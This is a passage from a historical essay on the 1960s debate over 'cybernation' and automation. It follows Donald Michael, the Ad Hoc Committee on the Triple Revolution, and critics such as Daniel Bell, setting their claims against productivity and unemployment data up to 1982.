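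The difference in temper between Michael and the committee is clearest on licensing. Michael had spent pages on why officials would find it hard to decide who could cybernate, when and where. The committee called for licensing in half a sentence, without saying who would need a license or on what grounds officials could refuse one. Licensing was also in tension with its other proposals. The committee rejected slowing technology so that industry could adapt, and it gave its planners the task of encouraging cybernation. Perhaps it meant the licenses only to steer investment away from towns that could not bear another closure. The planners would at least collect data on the effects of cybernation at different rates of innovation, which might have eased Michael's concern about the difficulty of proving harm. But his doubt that Congress would create a strong agency before a crisis applies fully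 to the committee's scheme.

Lee C. White, an assistant special counsel to the President, answered on April 6. He pointed to the war on poverty and to a proposed commission on technological change, and promised "thoughtful consideration". He did not use the word "cybernation" or mention a right to an income.

The memorandum spread widely outside the government. *Advertising Age* printed the full text in April, and Bassett and Roberts report that it circulated among civil rights activists and was on the curriculum of summer schools in Mississippi. In November 1964, Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* endorsed the analysis and added the Marxist conclusion that capitalism could not resolve the conflict between jobs and abundance. A critic in the conservative journal Modern Age called the thesis a fantasy, though one plausible enough to change many people's thinking, and complained of its "verbal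 confusions". *Some Roadblocks on the Way to a Cybernated World* (1966), in the *American Journal of Economics and Sociology*, reported a marked rise in interest and used the committee's phrase to define cybernation as the combination of the computer and the self-regulating machine.

### Cyberculture, and other people's cybernation

The same article looked forward to an "Age Of Cyberculture". That word came from Alice Mary Hilton, an automation consultant who signed the committee's letter. MacManus, in *Cyberculture 1960s-1990s and the Legacy of Alice Mary Hilton*, traces it to her 1963 book *Logic, Computing Machines, and Automation*. Hilton's starting point was close to Michael's. She thought that most people used "automation" too narrowly, to mean machine-directed production, and she apologized for adding to "the deluge of new terms". While Michael wanted a name for equipment, Hilton joined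 "cybernetics" to "culture" to name the social and cultural changes that came with it. She organized a conference on the "cybercultural revolution" in New York in 1964 and founded an institute to study it, but the institute faded out by the end of the decade.

Hilton and Michael both called the new machines slaves. Hilton thought they could emancipate people who were wise enough to be good masters, and she put the responsibility on the masters. Michael ended his report by wondering whether the slaves would run the world, perhaps for themselves.

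Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, used "cybernation" and "automation" interchangeably. In a passage from *Understanding Media* (1964) that Wiktionary reproduces, he writes "cybernation (or automation)" and describes it as a way of thinking about production as a whole, almost word for word as Diebold had described automation. He may have found the lines in Diebold or on the first page of Michael's report. Cybernation in McLuhan's sense is a method, which a planner could apply without deciding which machines had computers in them.

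Michael Harrington, who wrote *The Other America* and was another signer, also distinguished the two words. In *The Statues of Daedalus*, a chapter from *The Accidental Century*, Harrington (1965) uses "automation" for machines that feed back information and correct themselves, and "cybernation" for the further step of connecting them to computers so that they can respond to a nearly infinite range of contingencies. This distinction is tidier than Theobald's, because a machine that corrects itself is already somewhat flexible, and Reuther's lathe now clearly counts as automation.

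Harrington does not keep the two terms apart in his evidence. He reports that ten men in 1964 could make as many motor blocks as 400 men had made in 1954, but he does not say whether a computer controlled their machines, so the example could fit either term. He repeats the Bell System's figures, which Michael had used three years earlier. He then credits cybernation alone and predicts "almost totally cybernated" office services, although an office computer usually has no automatic machinery to control.

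The British industrialist Leon Bagrit instead broadened the older word "automation". He called his 1964 Reith Lectures for the BBC "The Age of Automation". Ludwig (1966), reviewing the published lectures in *The Soft Machine*, quotes him as saying that automation is "really an umbrella term" for a group of related systems, including data processing, computing for accounts, and the control of commercial and governmental activity as well as industry. Used this broadly, "automation" covers almost exactly what Michael had wanted "cybernation" to cover.

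| Writer | Word | What it named |
|---|---|---|
| Michael, 1962 | Cybernation | Automatic machines and computers, connected or not |
| Hilton, 1963 | Cyberculture | The way of life that computers and automation bring |
| Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964 | Cybernation | Computers combined with self-regulating machines, and the productive system that results |
| Theobald, 1964 | Cybernation | A computer controlling automated machinery |
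| McLuhan, 1964 | Cybernation or automation | Treating production as one system of information |
| Bagrit, 1964 | Automation | A family of systems that includes data processing |
| Harrington, 1965 | Cybernation | Self-correcting machines connected to computers |

### The meaning in dictionaries

Merriam-Webster, Wiktionary and Dictionary.com all define cybernation as the control of a process by computers. Wiktionary illustrates the word with McLuhan's passage, which fits the definition badly because McLuhan treats cybernation and automation as the same thing and does not mention a computer. Wiktionary also records an unrelated "cybernation", an online community that operates like a state, with an example from 2002. By then "cyber-" suggested the internet to most people. The meaning of Hilton's word had shifted in the same way, and magazines of the 1990s used it for digital culture.

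Bassett and Roberts say the original word was current in the early and middle 1960s and then fell into disuse. This is their judgment about the debate rather than a count of the word in print, and they add that even at its height cybernation mostly interested people already following the subject. The committee had tied the word to its prediction that work would end, which did not come true. Anyone who wanted a general term could also use "automation" in Bagrit's broad sense.

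The dictionary definitions include the arrangement of machines that Theobald and the committee described, but not their forecast of abundance. The definitions also exclude computers that don't control machinery. Michael's chapters on middle managers, government by computer and thinking machines are mostly about such computers, so the definitions don't cover a large part of *Cybernation*.

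## Whether cybernation was a break with earlier mechanization

Michael had argued that competition would force firms to adopt cybernation, but he said little about how they would pay for it. Mattick (1962) made this omission his main objection in *The Economics of Cybernation*. He accused Michael of a "fetishism of technology", of treating machines as the force that determines what happens to a society. Firms install a machine only if they can raise the capital and expect a profit on it. Mattick thought these conditions would limit the spread of cybernation well before technical obstacles did.

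Mattick found support in a new book by the economist Simon Kuznets, who distinguished potential technological change from the smaller part that firms build into their plants. Kuznets expected change to speed up over the next three decades but feared that private savings would not cover the cost. Mattick added that replacing the country's existing equipment would take generations. In chemicals, automation had multiplied the equipment per production worker by five or even ten, and the owners needed a profit on all of it. American governments spent $41.2 billion on unemployment and social welfare in 1961. Mattick reckoned that twice the unemployment could roughly double that bill, and that the money would come out of the profits firms had hoped to gain from the machines.

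All this would slow cybernation but not stop it. Mattick conceded that a corporation with enough reserves would install the machines whatever the social consequences, and he still expected unemployment to grow. His point about causes is a stronger objection to Michael's case. Renault, the French state-owned carmaker, automated intensively after the war and then employed three times as many people as before, while the West European economy was expanding fast. The United States had 16 million unemployed in the Depression, long before anyone spoke of cybernation. When an automated American firm shed workers, the reason might therefore be slow investment in the whole economy rather than the machines, and we can't tell which from Michael's list of shrinking workforces.

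### Bell and the productivity figures

Daniel Bell made the best-known case against cybernation in "The Bogey of Automation", an essay in The New York Review of Books in August 1965. He attributed three claims to the Ad Hoc Committee: that cybernation broke radically with earlier mechanization in its economic effects, that technological change was accelerating, and that continuing high unemployment was the visible result. Bell answered that there was no such break, that nobody could prove an acceleration, and that unemployment was serious but had another cause. He opened with the proverb "For example is no proof", a fair criticism of Michael and the committee, who both argued from examples.

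Bell tested the claims against productivity figures. If machines were replacing people on a new scale, output per hour of work should have been rising much faster than before. Its average growth did increase, from 2 percent a year between 1909 and 1947 to 3 percent after the war. But the most striking gain was in agriculture, at 5.7 percent a year from 1947 to 1959, which Bell attributed to surplus workers leaving the farms for better-paid factory jobs. In manufacturing, the postwar average was only 2.5 percent.

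The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution had used the same measure and reached the opposite conclusion because it looked at only three years. Productivity rose by an average of more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, and the committee dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960. Leon Keyserling, an economist who agreed with most of Bell's essay, also thought the recent rates more relevant than long averages, and he expected them to persist or increase. But the committee's three years began as the country was coming out of a recession, when firms can usually raise output faster than they hire. The difference is also modest, since output per hour doubles in about 20 years at 3.5 percent and in about 23 years at 3 percent, and neither rate implies the "almost unlimited" capacity the committee described.

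Bell himself attributed unemployment to slow growth. If 70 million workers each produce 3 percent more per hour, the economy must create about two million jobs a year just to keep the same number of people at work. Another 1.5 million people a year were about to join the labor force. Output therefore had to grow by about 4.5 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising, and it had done so in only three of the previous eight years. Bell blamed the Eisenhower administration's policies and wanted the government to spend more on housing, transport, health and education.

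Bell cited a Civil Service Commission survey on the effect of computers themselves, which covered 1,325,000 employees in ten federal agencies. Over three years computers had displaced 1,628 of them, about one in 800. The agencies reassigned 77 percent of those displaced at the same level, and no more than 2 percent, or about 33 people, lost their jobs. This is good evidence against mass dismissals. But Michael had also warned of employers who hire fewer people without dismissing anyone, and the survey did not cover people who were never hired. Bell accepted that industries such as banking would now add fewer jobs than they would have without automation. He saw this as the ordinary way living standards rise, and remarked that without dial telephones the telephone industry would need every woman in the country.

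### Michael's reply

Michael replied in The New York Review of Books that November. He said that national averages hid the places where cybernation had already hit workers hard, and quoted Willard Wirtz, the Secretary of Labor, on the man with one foot on a hot stove and the other in a freezer, who is comfortable on average. Michael said it had taken ten years to learn how to fit the machines to business, and that he would be surprised if such crude statistics already showed their effects. He also quoted Solomon Fabricant, an authority on productivity, who warned that a steady national average could conceal serious problems if industries diverged widely. He distinguished his own forecast of a disrupted labor market from the committee's.

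Employment figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technological Trends in Major American Industries* (1966) illustrate his point about averages. Petroleum refineries were among the chief users of computers that help run a physical process, and their workforce fell by 26 percent between 1957 and 1964, from 153,900 to 113,900. Insurance carriers were among the heaviest users of office computers, and their workforce grew by 10 percent, to 895,200. Combined employment in the two industries rose by about 4 percent, a figure that hides the refinery losses. But the comparison also supports Bell, because both industries had computers and only one shrank, so computers alone cannot explain the loss.

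Bell replied in the same issue of The New York Review of Books, with some heat, that Michael had "simply waffled". Fabricant had also written that productivity was probably the best measure available, though not a good one, and that it showed no acceleration. Michael had said that no model could predict how fast an industry would cybernate, and Bell fairly objected that this was a sorry basis for predicting that it would. If cybernation was too new to affect the statistics, Bell could not use them to refute Michael, but Michael then had only individual cases to support a claim about the whole labor market. Fabricant's warning that the choice of years affects the result weakens the committee's three-year figure more than Bell's long averages.

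Ludwig noticed that one side was describing the dislocation full automation could bring, while the other was describing how little dislocation limited automation had caused so far. Michael would have objected to the first description, since he insisted that no serious student expected full automation soon and that unemployment would become desperate long before it came. But he and Bell were writing about different periods, since Michael's subject was always the next twenty years and Bell's was mostly the previous twenty.

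### Counting industries

Bell and Michael also disagreed about a Labor Department study of 36 major industries, which together employed almost half of all civilian workers. According to Bell, 14 of the industries could use computers to control production in the coming decade, 6 could use them only in offices, and the other 16 were unlikely to use them at all. If "cybernation" means computers controlling machinery, it could reach 14 industries, or 39 percent. Michael's definition also includes office computers that control no machinery, which raises the number to 20, or 56 percent. The number could be higher still, because he also counted automatic machines without computers, and some of the other 16 industries may have had those.

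Bell used the study to dismiss the idea of a manufacturing economy run by computers and a handful of workers. This is a good argument against the committee, especially since 8 of the 14 industries, such as oil refining and electric power, were already highly mechanized. It is a weaker argument against Michael, who had expected much of the change to happen in offices.

Michael disputed the count. The people he asked about the study said that it had a different purpose and did not yield such figures, and he argued that no careful forecaster could rule computers out of an industry's production for ten years. Bell pointed to the study's terms of reference, which covered new machines likely to affect labor requirements over the next decade. He then restated his finding more cautiously, saying that the study made no reference to computers as likely to be of use in 16 industries. In August he had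 written that it found "no likelihood" of computers in those industries, a stronger claim than the lack of a reference supports.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics extended the study to 40 industries in 1966 and reported that computers were in use "in all branches of industry, business, and government". It gave an unofficial estimate of 25,000 computer systems installed by the middle of 1965. Only about 400 computers were helping to run industrial processes, and in nearly all of them an operator still set the controls after reading the computer's results. In fewer than a dozen systems, some still being tested, the computer set the controls itself. The number of examples of cybernation in 1965 therefore depended on whether the word covered all computer systems, only those that helped run industrial processes, or only those that set the controls themselves.

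### Seligman and Simon

The economist Ben Seligman, who had signed the committee's letter, did not believe faster growth would help the people whom machines displaced. In Commentary, he argued that cars, steel, food processing and clothing were mature industries whose sales would probably never grow enough to replace the lost jobs. Automation let them keep up with normal growth in their markets while employing fewer people. Retraining had not helped much either. Of 65,000 people who enrolled in a federal program, 27,500 received training in 1963, and only 17,000 managed to use it.

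Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, disagreed with Seligman about jobs, but his predictions about machines were at least as bold as Michael's. He called himself a technological radical and an economic conservative. The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020) quotes his forecast that "within 20 years" machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Yet in Dissent's *The Automation Bogy* he listed Michael and Seligman among the "criers of alarm" who were distracting liberals from more important problems.

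Bell quoted the example that connects these positions. Suppose a computer does arithmetic a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper but takes dictation only a hundred times faster than a stenographer. An hour of computer time replaces more hours of bookkeeping than of dictation, so a firm that has to pay for the computer will use it on the accounts. Simon expected the number of bookkeepers per thousand employees to fall and the number of stenographers to rise. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it means people can still have work even when machines outdo them at everything.

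Even if this argument is right, the work may pay very little. If computer time became cheap enough, a stenographer could compete with it only by accepting a very low wage. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 illustrated the danger with horses. The United States had about 20 million working horses in 1910, after their numbers had long been growing and their hours shortening. A commission on horse employment in 1907 would probably have forecast more of the same. Cars, trucks and tractors then replaced the horses, and no amount of government spending could have saved their jobs. The reviewer did not expect the same to happen to people, because people can vote. He thought the real question was how workers and owners of capital would divide the national income, which had also been Theobald's question.

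### The commission of 1966

Congress had meanwhile asked for an official answer, and the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress gave one in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). The commission's members included Bell and Walter Reuther, whose lathe Michael had used as an example. Thomas J. Watson Jr. of IBM was also a member, but he dissociated himself from any recommendation involving computers because his company sold them.

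The commission concluded that the pace of technological change had increased and might increase further, but that "a sharp break" had not occurred and was unlikely in the next decade. Its productivity figures were close to Bell's. Annual productivity growth in the whole private economy rose from 2 percent before the end of the war to 3.2 percent between 1947 and 1965, but without agriculture the later figure was only 2.5 percent. The commission also considered a study of 20 major innovations, in which the average time from basic discovery to commercial product fell from 37 years in the early twentieth century to 14 years after 1945. A second study, of 12 innovations in four industries, found only a slight and unclear tendency for new methods to spread faster. The commission inferred that most of the major discoveries likely to have a significant economic effect by 1976 had already reached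 an identifiable stage of commercial development.

None of this settles Michael's claim about a difference in kind. The commission said it did not know whether the computer was more revolutionary than the telephone or electric power, and it could not have found out from its measures. A machine might do something wholly new, such as learning from experience, and still add no more to output per hour than an electric motor did. The figures do rule out a sudden break in the economy as a whole before 1965. The biggest displacement of the period was in farming, and it had little to do with cybernation in either sense. The number of farm owners and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964, while farmers adopted cotton pickers, combines and chemicals.

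Members of the commission interpreted the same numbers differently. Reuther and four others pointed out that productivity was growing more than 50 percent faster than before the war, and complained that the report lacked urgency. Two of the businessmen saw automation as a logical extension of two centuries of progress. Although the commission rejected the Ad Hoc Committee's diagnosis, it recommended public jobs for the hard-core unemployed and an income floor for families, which were similar to some of the committee's remedies.

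### Unemployment and the war

Official unemployment averaged 6.7 percent in 1961, 5.5 in 1962, 5.7 in 1963, 5.2 in 1964 and 4.5 in 1965. It then fell to 3.8 percent in 1966 and 1967, 3.6 in 1968 and 3.5 in 1969. In May 1966 Simon wrote in The New York Review of Books that the decline up to then proved that economic institutions, rather than technology, determine the level of employment.

The Vietnam War complicates the evidence but does not explain the whole decline in unemployment. The rate was already down to about 5 percent in August 1964, according to Conversable Economist (2014), before the United States sent combat troops in large numbers. The commission credited the tax cuts and other fiscal policies that began early that year, and warned against complacency because of a "short-run need" for defense spending.

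The fall in unemployment refutes the committee's claim that private industry had almost stopped creating jobs for good, and shows that many people without work in 1963 were employable once employers wanted to hire them. It does not refute the committee's view of military spending. According to the memorandum, that spending supported 6 to 8 million jobs directly and at least as many indirectly, so a war should reduce unemployment. Bell, on the other side of the debate, had made the same prediction when he quoted an economist who asked whether anyone thought unemployment would persist through another war like the one in Korea.

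Michael had asked whether American society could have full employment without a war. Bell answered with a list of countries, including West Germany, France and Japan, that had managed it for ten years and were short of labor. Mattick had already observed that Western Europe was automating while its labor force grew. These cases show that a country could automate and still have full employment in peacetime, but they don't show that Congress would vote for the necessary spending.

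The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The committee put the number who wanted jobs at over 8 million, twice the official figure. In *Automation Anxiety*, the journalist Akst (2013) reports that the proportion of men outside the labor force tripled between 1960 and 2009, to 18 percent. Some had retired early, but others had lost factory jobs and never returned. Akst thinks automation did disproportionate harm to less skilled workers but did not overturn the basic logic of the economy.

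### Michael's forecasts in 1982

The twenty years covered by Michael's forecast ended in 1982, when unemployment averaged 9.7 percent, the highest rate since the Second World War. The main cause was a recession brought on by high interest rates, and the rate was back to 5.5 percent by 1988. Neither the high unemployment of 1982 nor the low unemployment of 1969 is good evidence of whether Michael was right.

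The number of jobs is a better test. About 67 million Americans had civilian jobs in 1962 and almost 100 million in 1982. Michael had expected 80 million more people but only 20 percent more workers. The population grew by about 45 million and the labor force by more than half, partly because so many women took paid work. He had assumed that social attitudes would not change in any major way, but attitudes toward women doing paid work did.

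His more specific forecasts did no better by that date. Banks had more tellers than in 1962, and cash machines identified customers by a card and number rather than a fingerprint. Corporate cuts to middle management mostly came later. Most people had not gained the free time that worried him, although Akst found the Interior Department still warning in 1974 that leisure might become "the most perplexing problem of the future".

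Michael also forecast that by 1982 machines outside the laboratory would do original thinking as good as that of most middle-level employees. No machine came close by then. Machines can do it now, about forty years later than he expected.
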